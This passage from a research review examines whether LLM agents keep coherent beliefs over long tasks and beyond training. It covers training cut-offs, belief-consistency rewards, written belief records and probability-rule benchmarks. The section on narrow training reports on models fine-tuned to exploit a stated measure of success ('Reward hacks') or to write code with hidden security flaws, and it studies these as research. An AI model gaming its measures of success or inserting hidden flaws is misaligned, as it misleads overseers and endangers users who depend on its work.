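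A smaller test in the same study compares the model's forecasts with its own later beliefs. The model first gave a probability that the task would fail, and Yi and Song checked whether this predicted a failure in its fifth imagined update. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the results for three harnesses were 0.52, 0.45 and 0.17. The early forecasts did about as well as guessing in the first two harnesses and tended to point the wrong way in the third. The updates were still imagined, and there were only eight tasks.

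### Training methods that target drift

Zou and colleagues argue that drifting beliefs can misdirect training. They assume that an agent makes larger mistakes updating its beliefs when those beliefs are already far from the truth. On that assumption, past a certain point the agent stops making progress on average, however many more questions it asks.

Suppose a good question raises an agent's estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, but the agent later gets stuck and fails. An algorithm such as PPO, without discounting, may credit the question with the final reward minus the earlier estimate, which is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Training then makes the agent less likely to ask that question again. If the calculation stops where the agent gets stuck, the credit is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

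The T3 method cuts off a training episode when it detects that the agent is stuck. In a number-guessing game, it stops the episode at any guess that earlier feedback has already ruled out, which directly checks coherence over time. In other tasks, it looks for several uninformative questions in a row or for estimates that keep moving away from the truth.

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on five tasks, with and without these cut-offs. The table gives accuracy on three of them. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

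| Training | Number guessing | Identifying circuits | Recommending films |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 12.5% | 27.7% |
| PPO | 91.6% | 61.7% | 24.3% |
| PPO with T3 | 94.0% | 77.8% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 61.3% | 79.3% | 12.0% |
| GRPO with T3 | 91.4% | 81.3% | 32.7% |
| GSPO | 96.1% | 77.7% | 14.7% |
| GSPO with T3 | 99.7% | 81.0% | 55.7% |

The paper's summary gives the largest gain as 30 points, but GSPO gained 41 points on film recommendations. T3 raised 17 of 18 scores across all tasks and algorithms.

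Part of the improvement comes from shorter episodes. On the circuit task, the researchers also tried ending PPO's episodes at random, with a 10% chance at each step. This raised accuracy from 62% to 69%, almost half of the gain from T3. When the chance was 20% or more, accuracy was lower than with no cut-offs.

In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for beliefs that match what it sees next. In their method, ReBel, the agent states its beliefs before each action, for example that a key is in a box. The consistency reward is the share of checkable statements that the next observation supports. If it supports two of three checkable statements, the reward is 2/3. When a statement becomes checkable only later, the reward goes to the step where the agent made it.

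ReBel also changes training to compare each action with actions from other steps where the agent stated the same beliefs, which helps separate bad choices from bad beliefs.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded at 93.2% of simulated household tasks when trained with ReBel, compared with 72.8% when trained with GRPO. On the type of task that takes the most steps, the success rates were 96.5% and 53.5%. But in a separate breakdown, the consistency reward contributed little.

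| Training | Success on household tasks |
|---|---|
| GRPO after SFT | 60.9% |
| Adding stated beliefs | 78.1% |
| Adding comparisons under the same beliefs | 93.0% |
| Adding the consistency reward | 96.9% |

The final gain of 3.9 points is smaller than the full method's standard deviation between runs, 4.1 points. Most of the benefit came from writing beliefs down and making fairer comparisons. The consistency reward also checks beliefs against observations, so it makes them agree with one another only by making them more accurate.

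### Whether outcome reward fails or is only slow

Agents may need such methods because outcome reward doesn't produce coherence, or because it produces coherence slowly. Results from number guessing suggest that it is slow. Outcome reward alone raised accuracy from 21% to between 61% and 96%, and an agent can hardly win that often unless most of its guesses fit the earlier feedback. Part of ReBel's advantage was also speed, since it reached GRPO's final success rate with less than half the training. Commercial models receive much more training than these small ones, so they may become as coherent without special methods.

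The film recommendation results support the first explanation. With outcome reward alone, all three algorithms left the model less accurate than it was before training. Zou and colleagues also found that ordinary training often levelled off, and that its rewards sometimes collapsed after early progress. More training of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help such a run.

GRPO was furthest behind ReBel on the longest household tasks. This may still fit the long-task argument, because in the compounding example the pressure towards coherence was greatest at an intermediate length. GRPO might therefore have done better if it had started with shorter tasks.

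Training with outcome reward seems able to produce coherence when agents succeed fairly often and their mistakes show up quickly, but it can stall on harder tasks. Both studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and their main results measure success rather than contradictions. A better test would continue ordinary training for many times longer and count the contradictions per step throughout.

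### Records outside the model

An agent can also avoid contradictions by keeping its beliefs in a written record. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a record, called PoS, which works with existing models and needs no training. It lists the relevant objects and their states, the goal, and what the agent still has to learn or do. The agent updates the record after each action, and a checker running on the same model then looks for entries that conflict with the evidence or with one another, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed.

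The table compares PoS with an agent that is given the full history of its actions and observations. ALFWorld is the set of household tasks used to test ReBel, and LOCA-Bench tests agents as descriptions of their surroundings grow longer.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | PoS without consistency checks | PoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7% | 73.9% | 88.8% |
| ALFWorld, Kimi-K3 | 81.3% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
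| ALFWorld, GLM-5.3 | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| LOCA-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 44.6% | 56.4% |
| LOCA-Bench, Kimi-K3 | 69.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% |
| LOCA-Bench, GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 62.7% | 70.9% |

On LOCA-Bench, a record without consistency checks was no better than the full history for two of the models and only slightly better for the third. With the checks, all three scored 5 to 13 points higher than with the full history. This suggests that fairly recent models still write down beliefs that conflict with each other or with the evidence, and fail tasks as a result. On ALFWorld, the checks raised the two stronger models' scores by only about 2 points, compared with 15 for the weakest.

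Some of the gain may come from extra computation. On a benchmark of software fault diagnosis, PoS used about five times as many tokens as the full-history agent, and removing the consistency checks cut that use by roughly a third. Stronger models generally got stuck less often, but on the same benchmark Kimi-K3 got stuck in 74% of episodes, compared with 53% for GLM-5.3, even though Kimi-K3 was slightly more accurate.

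Commercial agents use written records too. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that keeps notes when a session grows longer than the model can read at once. The model can then look up requirements, failed attempts and test results from earlier in the session.

A model can rely heavily on the reasoning it has already written. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. The same model scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard test, which removes that reasoning after every move.

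An outcome reward is the same whether an agent works out consistent beliefs from its history at every step or looks them up in its notes. If notes are always available during training, the model may face little pressure to manage without them. A long task horizon is therefore evidence about the model, its notes and its tools together. To estimate the model's own contribution, researchers could delete the notes partway through a task, keep the history of commands and results, and check whether the model arrives at the same beliefs again.

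## Whether coherence carries over to tasks outside training

Suppose training has made an agent consistent when it repairs web servers. That consistency might extend to new cases of the same task, such as a fault the agent has never met. It might extend to new subjects, such as databases, or to new wordings, such as a question about a web server posed as a bet. Or it might extend to beliefs that no training task used, such as the agent's opinions about medicine.

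The competing views differ most about beliefs that the training tasks don't use. If training removes only the contradictions that lower reward, and no task depends on a model's opinions about medicine, those opinions should stay as contradictory as they were. The long-task argument predicts more coherence there only if training teaches something general, such as the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. Even that rule may not be enough, because the agent also needs to reach the same estimate whenever it considers the same evidence. If it estimates A at 0.7 in one conversation and at 0.5 in another, it will answer 0.7 when asked about A in the first and 0.5 when asked about not-A in the second. Those answers add up to 1.2, even though the agent applied the rule correctly both times.

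### Learning to act on stated beliefs

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tests whether a model follows the decision rule and whether its probability estimate is stable. The researchers turned 20 public datasets into short written cases. In one, a student has passed none of nine university courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support if it estimates the probability of dropping out at more than 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

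Each case came in eight framings with the same threshold. The framings were of four types: paying for protection, betting or trading, choosing between a sure and an uncertain payment, and weighing errors or rewards given only as ratios. In one bet, the model could stake 100 to win 1,000 if the student dropped out. Other costs raised the threshold to as much as 90.9%.

The researchers tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models had to answer without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer, and the larger models did only slightly better. Mentioning payoffs in a case also shifted the models' probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation.

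The researchers then used SFT to train each model to answer with the average probability it had given in conversations that mentioned no payoffs, along with the action that followed from that probability. The training answers never included the true outcome, so they could make a model more consistent without making it better informed.

Five of the 20 subjects never appeared in training. Each training run also left out two framings. In half of the runs, these were both framings of one type. In the other half, they came from different types, so the model still trained on similar framings. The table shows how well the training carried over when models answered without reasoning.

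| Test | Actions that contradict the stated belief | Change in belief when payoffs appear |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Within 3 points of familiar subjects for five models, lower for the sixth | Two to three times as large as on familiar subjects |
| New framings | More frequent, at 16 to 43% when training had no framing of that type | At most 2 points larger than with familiar framings |

The rule for choosing an action therefore carried over more easily to new subjects than to new framings, while the stability of the belief carried over more easily to new framings. Every model still did better on both measures than before training, even in its worst category.

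The results were less clear when models reasoned first. Before training, three of the larger models contradicted themselves in only 5 to 8% of decisions. Training on worked calculations lowered this to under 2% on familiar framings. But on unfamiliar types of framing, three of the six models did worse than before. They may have learned a calculation that suited the payoffs they practised on and lost some flexibility.

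Another version of the training taught models to notice when a case left out one of the costs, which makes a justified decision impossible. Before this training, models answering without reasoning correctly identified which cost was missing, or that none was, in only 11 to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. The trained models still contradicted their beliefs in 12 to 27% of the cases that gave all the costs. Passing complete cases to a separately trained model gave better results.

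### What imitation implies about reward

This experiment used no RL. The models learned by imitating correct answers, which is evidence that a model can learn to act on its beliefs without being trained on the consequences of its actions. The experiment gives little support to the case for pretraining, since all six models had been pretrained and still failed often. The training answers paired each probability with the action it justified, which ordinary text rarely does.

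The imitation study also doesn't show that training by reward would carry over less well, because the researchers didn't train any model by reward on the same cases. The closest match is the sequential reward that Sun and colleagues used, which lost almost all of its benefit on their weather task when the model didn't state a probability first. The researchers in the imitation study asked for a probability in every decision, so the gains they found may also depend on the model stating one.

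The training also did nothing to make beliefs about different claims consistent with each other, so a model could score perfectly on this test and still assign a probability of 0.7 to both "the student will drop out" and "the student will graduate".

### When narrow training disturbs other beliefs

Training on one subject can make a model less coherent about others. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and looked for answers that no one could sincerely hold at once. The questions covered clear-cut values (such as whether it is fine to keep the cash from a lost wallet), high-stakes advice (for example, about driving after four beers), and the model's own abilities, goals and views on AI safety.

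The researchers chose short, clear questions because a coherent model may vary its answers to an ambiguous one. They also avoided matters of taste, since a model with no preference between two options might name either. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted each set of 20 answers into groups, with compatible answers in the same group. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the spread is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

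and e^H is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives 2, and a split of 19 to 1 gives about 1.2.

The 16 ordinary models, which ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 effective positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94% of the questions.

The narrow models were all GPT-4.1 models with further SFT. Their training examples included code with hidden security flaws, answers that exploit a stated measure of success, economics answers with a political slant, and harmless personal details that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. The model trained to exploit measures of success is called "Reward hacks", but it learned from written examples and received no reward.

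The narrow models' spread was higher by 0.10 to 0.85. The insecure-code model had an average spread of 0.89, equivalent to 2.4 positions per question. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. The biography model was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Its training apparently strengthened an association with Hitler more than any settled belief about itself.

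Graham and colleagues also asked 20 short, mostly factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with a tip offered and with a threat. Every ordinary model kept to one position across all three versions on at least 17 questions, while the insecure-code and reward-hacks models never did. Most of the variation occurred between answers to the same wording, so different wordings don't explain the contradictions.

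Loss of ability may explain part of the result. The insecure-code and reward-hacks models scored 16 and 20 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1 on school mathematics. But most of the other narrow models lost no measurable ability and were still less coherent than the ordinary models.

Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced the spread by 0.16 to 0.33 in the three models the researchers tried it on, but the spread stayed above its original level. Mixing the economics examples with an equal number of ordinary ones restored coherence, though the researchers ran only a few such trials.

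These findings complicate the case that training on prediction makes beliefs coherent. SFT scores the probability of each token, just as pretraining does, yet in this study it made models contradict themselves on subjects that the examples never mentioned. The effect of mixing in ordinary examples suggests that the breadth of the training text matters as well as the kind of score. RL on a narrow task might also make models contradict themselves, but the study didn't include a model trained that way.

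The consistency of the ordinary models isn't clear evidence that agentic training makes beliefs more coherent, either. These models include 2024 chat models, such as GPT-4o mini, which predate most agentic training. The test is also lenient by design. It counts only glaring contradictions and doesn't compare probabilities.

Graham and colleagues also dispute Hägele and colleagues' finding that variation makes up a growing share of larger models' errors on hard questions. They compared the smallest and largest models in three open families on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. Four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagreed, were lower for the largest model in every family. The comparison is between model sizes, so it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and RL.

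### Uneven agreement with the rules of probability

Tests that ask for probabilities reveal smaller inconsistencies. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) shows that the same model can do well on one rule of probability and badly on another.

The conjunction rule is that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. For example, a student can't be more likely to pass an exam with top marks than to pass it. Claude Opus 4.6 broke this rule in 0% of items.

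The second test, called dose-response, gives the model four cases with steadily stronger evidence, such as students who have completed one, two, three and four practice papers. The researchers expect the model to give a higher probability of passing at each step, and they count a reversal when the probability falls. Opus 4.6 reversed the expected order in 29.2% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random answers without ties.

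The table includes a third test from the same benchmark, in which the model separately gives the probability that something will succeed and the probability that it will fail. The two should add up to 100%.

| Model | Conjunction rule broken | Expected order reversed | Average sum for success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% | 105.1% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% | 112.2% |
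| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% | 106.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% | 94.9% |

Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, corrects one-step rules more readily than reasoning over a sequence of evidence. But a model isn't necessarily incoherent if its estimate falls when seemingly favorable evidence is added. A model might give a student a 70% chance of passing after three practice papers and 65% after four, perhaps because the students who do a fourth paper are the ones who are struggling. No bet guarantees a profit against those two estimates. By contrast, if a model gives 0.6 to A and 0.7 to "A and B", a bettor can sell it a ticket on "A and B" for 0.70 and buy one on A from it for 0.60, for a sure profit of at least 0.10.

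The reversal contradicts the model's other beliefs only if those beliefs make a fourth completed paper evidence of passing. Suppose the model estimates that 30% of students who pass and 20% of those who fail complete exactly three papers, while 20% of those who pass and 10% of those who fail complete exactly four. The ratio of the two percentages is 1.5 for three papers and 2 for four, so by Bayes' rule the model should give a higher probability of passing after four papers. The test would measure coherence if it also asked for these percentages.

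Random variation could also produce many of the reversals. If a model's average estimate rises by 2 points at each step, and single answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 32% of comparisons between neighbouring steps will be reversed. Averaging five answers at each step would reduce this to about 15%. Variation between conversations is a form of inconsistency, but it isn't a failure to understand which way the evidence points.

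The sums of the success and failure probabilities are better evidence that coherence is uneven, because they test a rule that every coherent set of beliefs must satisfy. Opus 4.6 never broke the conjunction rule, yet its sums averaged about 95% instead of 100%. The conjunction rule is easier to satisfy because a model that gives 70% to A and 40% to "A and B" can be wrong by 20 points on either without breaking it, whereas any error in one of two complementary probabilities changes their sum.

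The sums were correct for all models when a scenario stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. The errors appeared only when the models had to form their own estimates. This is consistent with models knowing the rule but not reliably reaching the same estimate twice. Newer models may do better, since Claude Opus 5.5 was among the most coherent models in Potash's test.

### The same models before and after post-training

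Cho and Koshiyama also compared pretrained models with the chat versions that developers made from them, which is close to the comparison at the centre of the dispute. Their 60 scenarios cover everyday matters such as exams, exercise and shop openings, which probably no reward targeted. The table gives the average sum of the probabilities for success and failure.

| Model | Pretrained | Chat version | Closer to 100%? |
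|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6% | 109.0% | Yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6% | 78.6% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4% | 84.5% | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1% | 102.1% | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3% | 107.3% | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6% | 118.7% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9% | 121.9% | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9% | 112.2% | No |
| Gemma-2-2b | 82.5% | 136.0% | No |

The chat version's sum was closer to 100% than the pretrained model's in four of the ten pairs and further away in six. It was also slightly closer in an eleventh pair, from Mistral, but only 11% of that pretrained model's answers were readable. The paper describes post-training as reducing the bias in all five Qwen models, but post-training moved the sum further from 100% in the two smallest Qwen3 models.

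Errors can also cancel out in an average, so Qwen3-14B's 99.9% doesn't mean that each pair of probabilities was consistent. The pretrained Llama 8B and 70B models gave readable answers only about 60% of the time.

Qwen's developers combined GRPO with DPO, while Llama 3's used DPO with an emphasis on helpfulness. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that this difference may explain why the sums fell for every Qwen model and rose for every Llama model. None of the ten pairs isolates the effect of RL or agentic training, but they do show that post-training as a whole doesn't reliably make a model's probabilities more coherent in subjects the training didn't target.

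### Evidence from reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have trained an agent by reward on long tasks and then tested whether its beliefs about unrelated subjects are consistent. Sin and colleagues tested their agents on two benchmarks outside training, but those tasks, like the training tasks, consisted of gathering evidence and deciding when to answer. The chess and Go results concern positions in the game each program was trained on.

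Two studies of RL on short tasks come closer to testing whether coherence carries over. In one, by Damani and colleagues, RL-trained models' confidence in incompatible answers added up to more than 100% on new tasks, though the excess was smaller for the model trained with the Brier reward. That model's confidence also varied less between separate attempts that reached the same answer.

Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics and saw a related pattern on other subjects. Ordinary RL slightly increased accuracy on those subjects but worsened the Brier score from 0.46 to 0.49. A model given brief SFT before RL with the Brier reward was the best calibrated on them, but its accuracy there dropped considerably, possibly because the SFT caused it to lose some of its earlier knowledge.

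The other study, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), tested coherence more directly. Chandak, Goel and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward scored each answer separately, combining accuracy with a Brier score on the news questions and using only a Brier score on the Metaculus questions.

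The researchers checked whether the trained model's probabilities for related yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028 were consistent. One measure is based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, much like the measure Andrews and Sarkar use. The other compares the model's inconsistencies with those random noise would produce. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on these measures, but its appendix reports 15% and 4%.

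Coherence therefore improved even though the reward didn't score it, as it did in the experiment by Damani and colleagues. But the training had included yes-or-no forecasts, so these were new cases of a familiar task. Calibration carried over further, to tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning.

In a comparison of rewards on separate forecasting questions, a model rewarded only for accuracy scored worse on its probabilities than it would have by always stating zero confidence. Most agentic training uses that kind of reward, so the gains Chandak and colleagues found may not extend to it. Even with the better reward, the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation were less consistent with each other after training than before.
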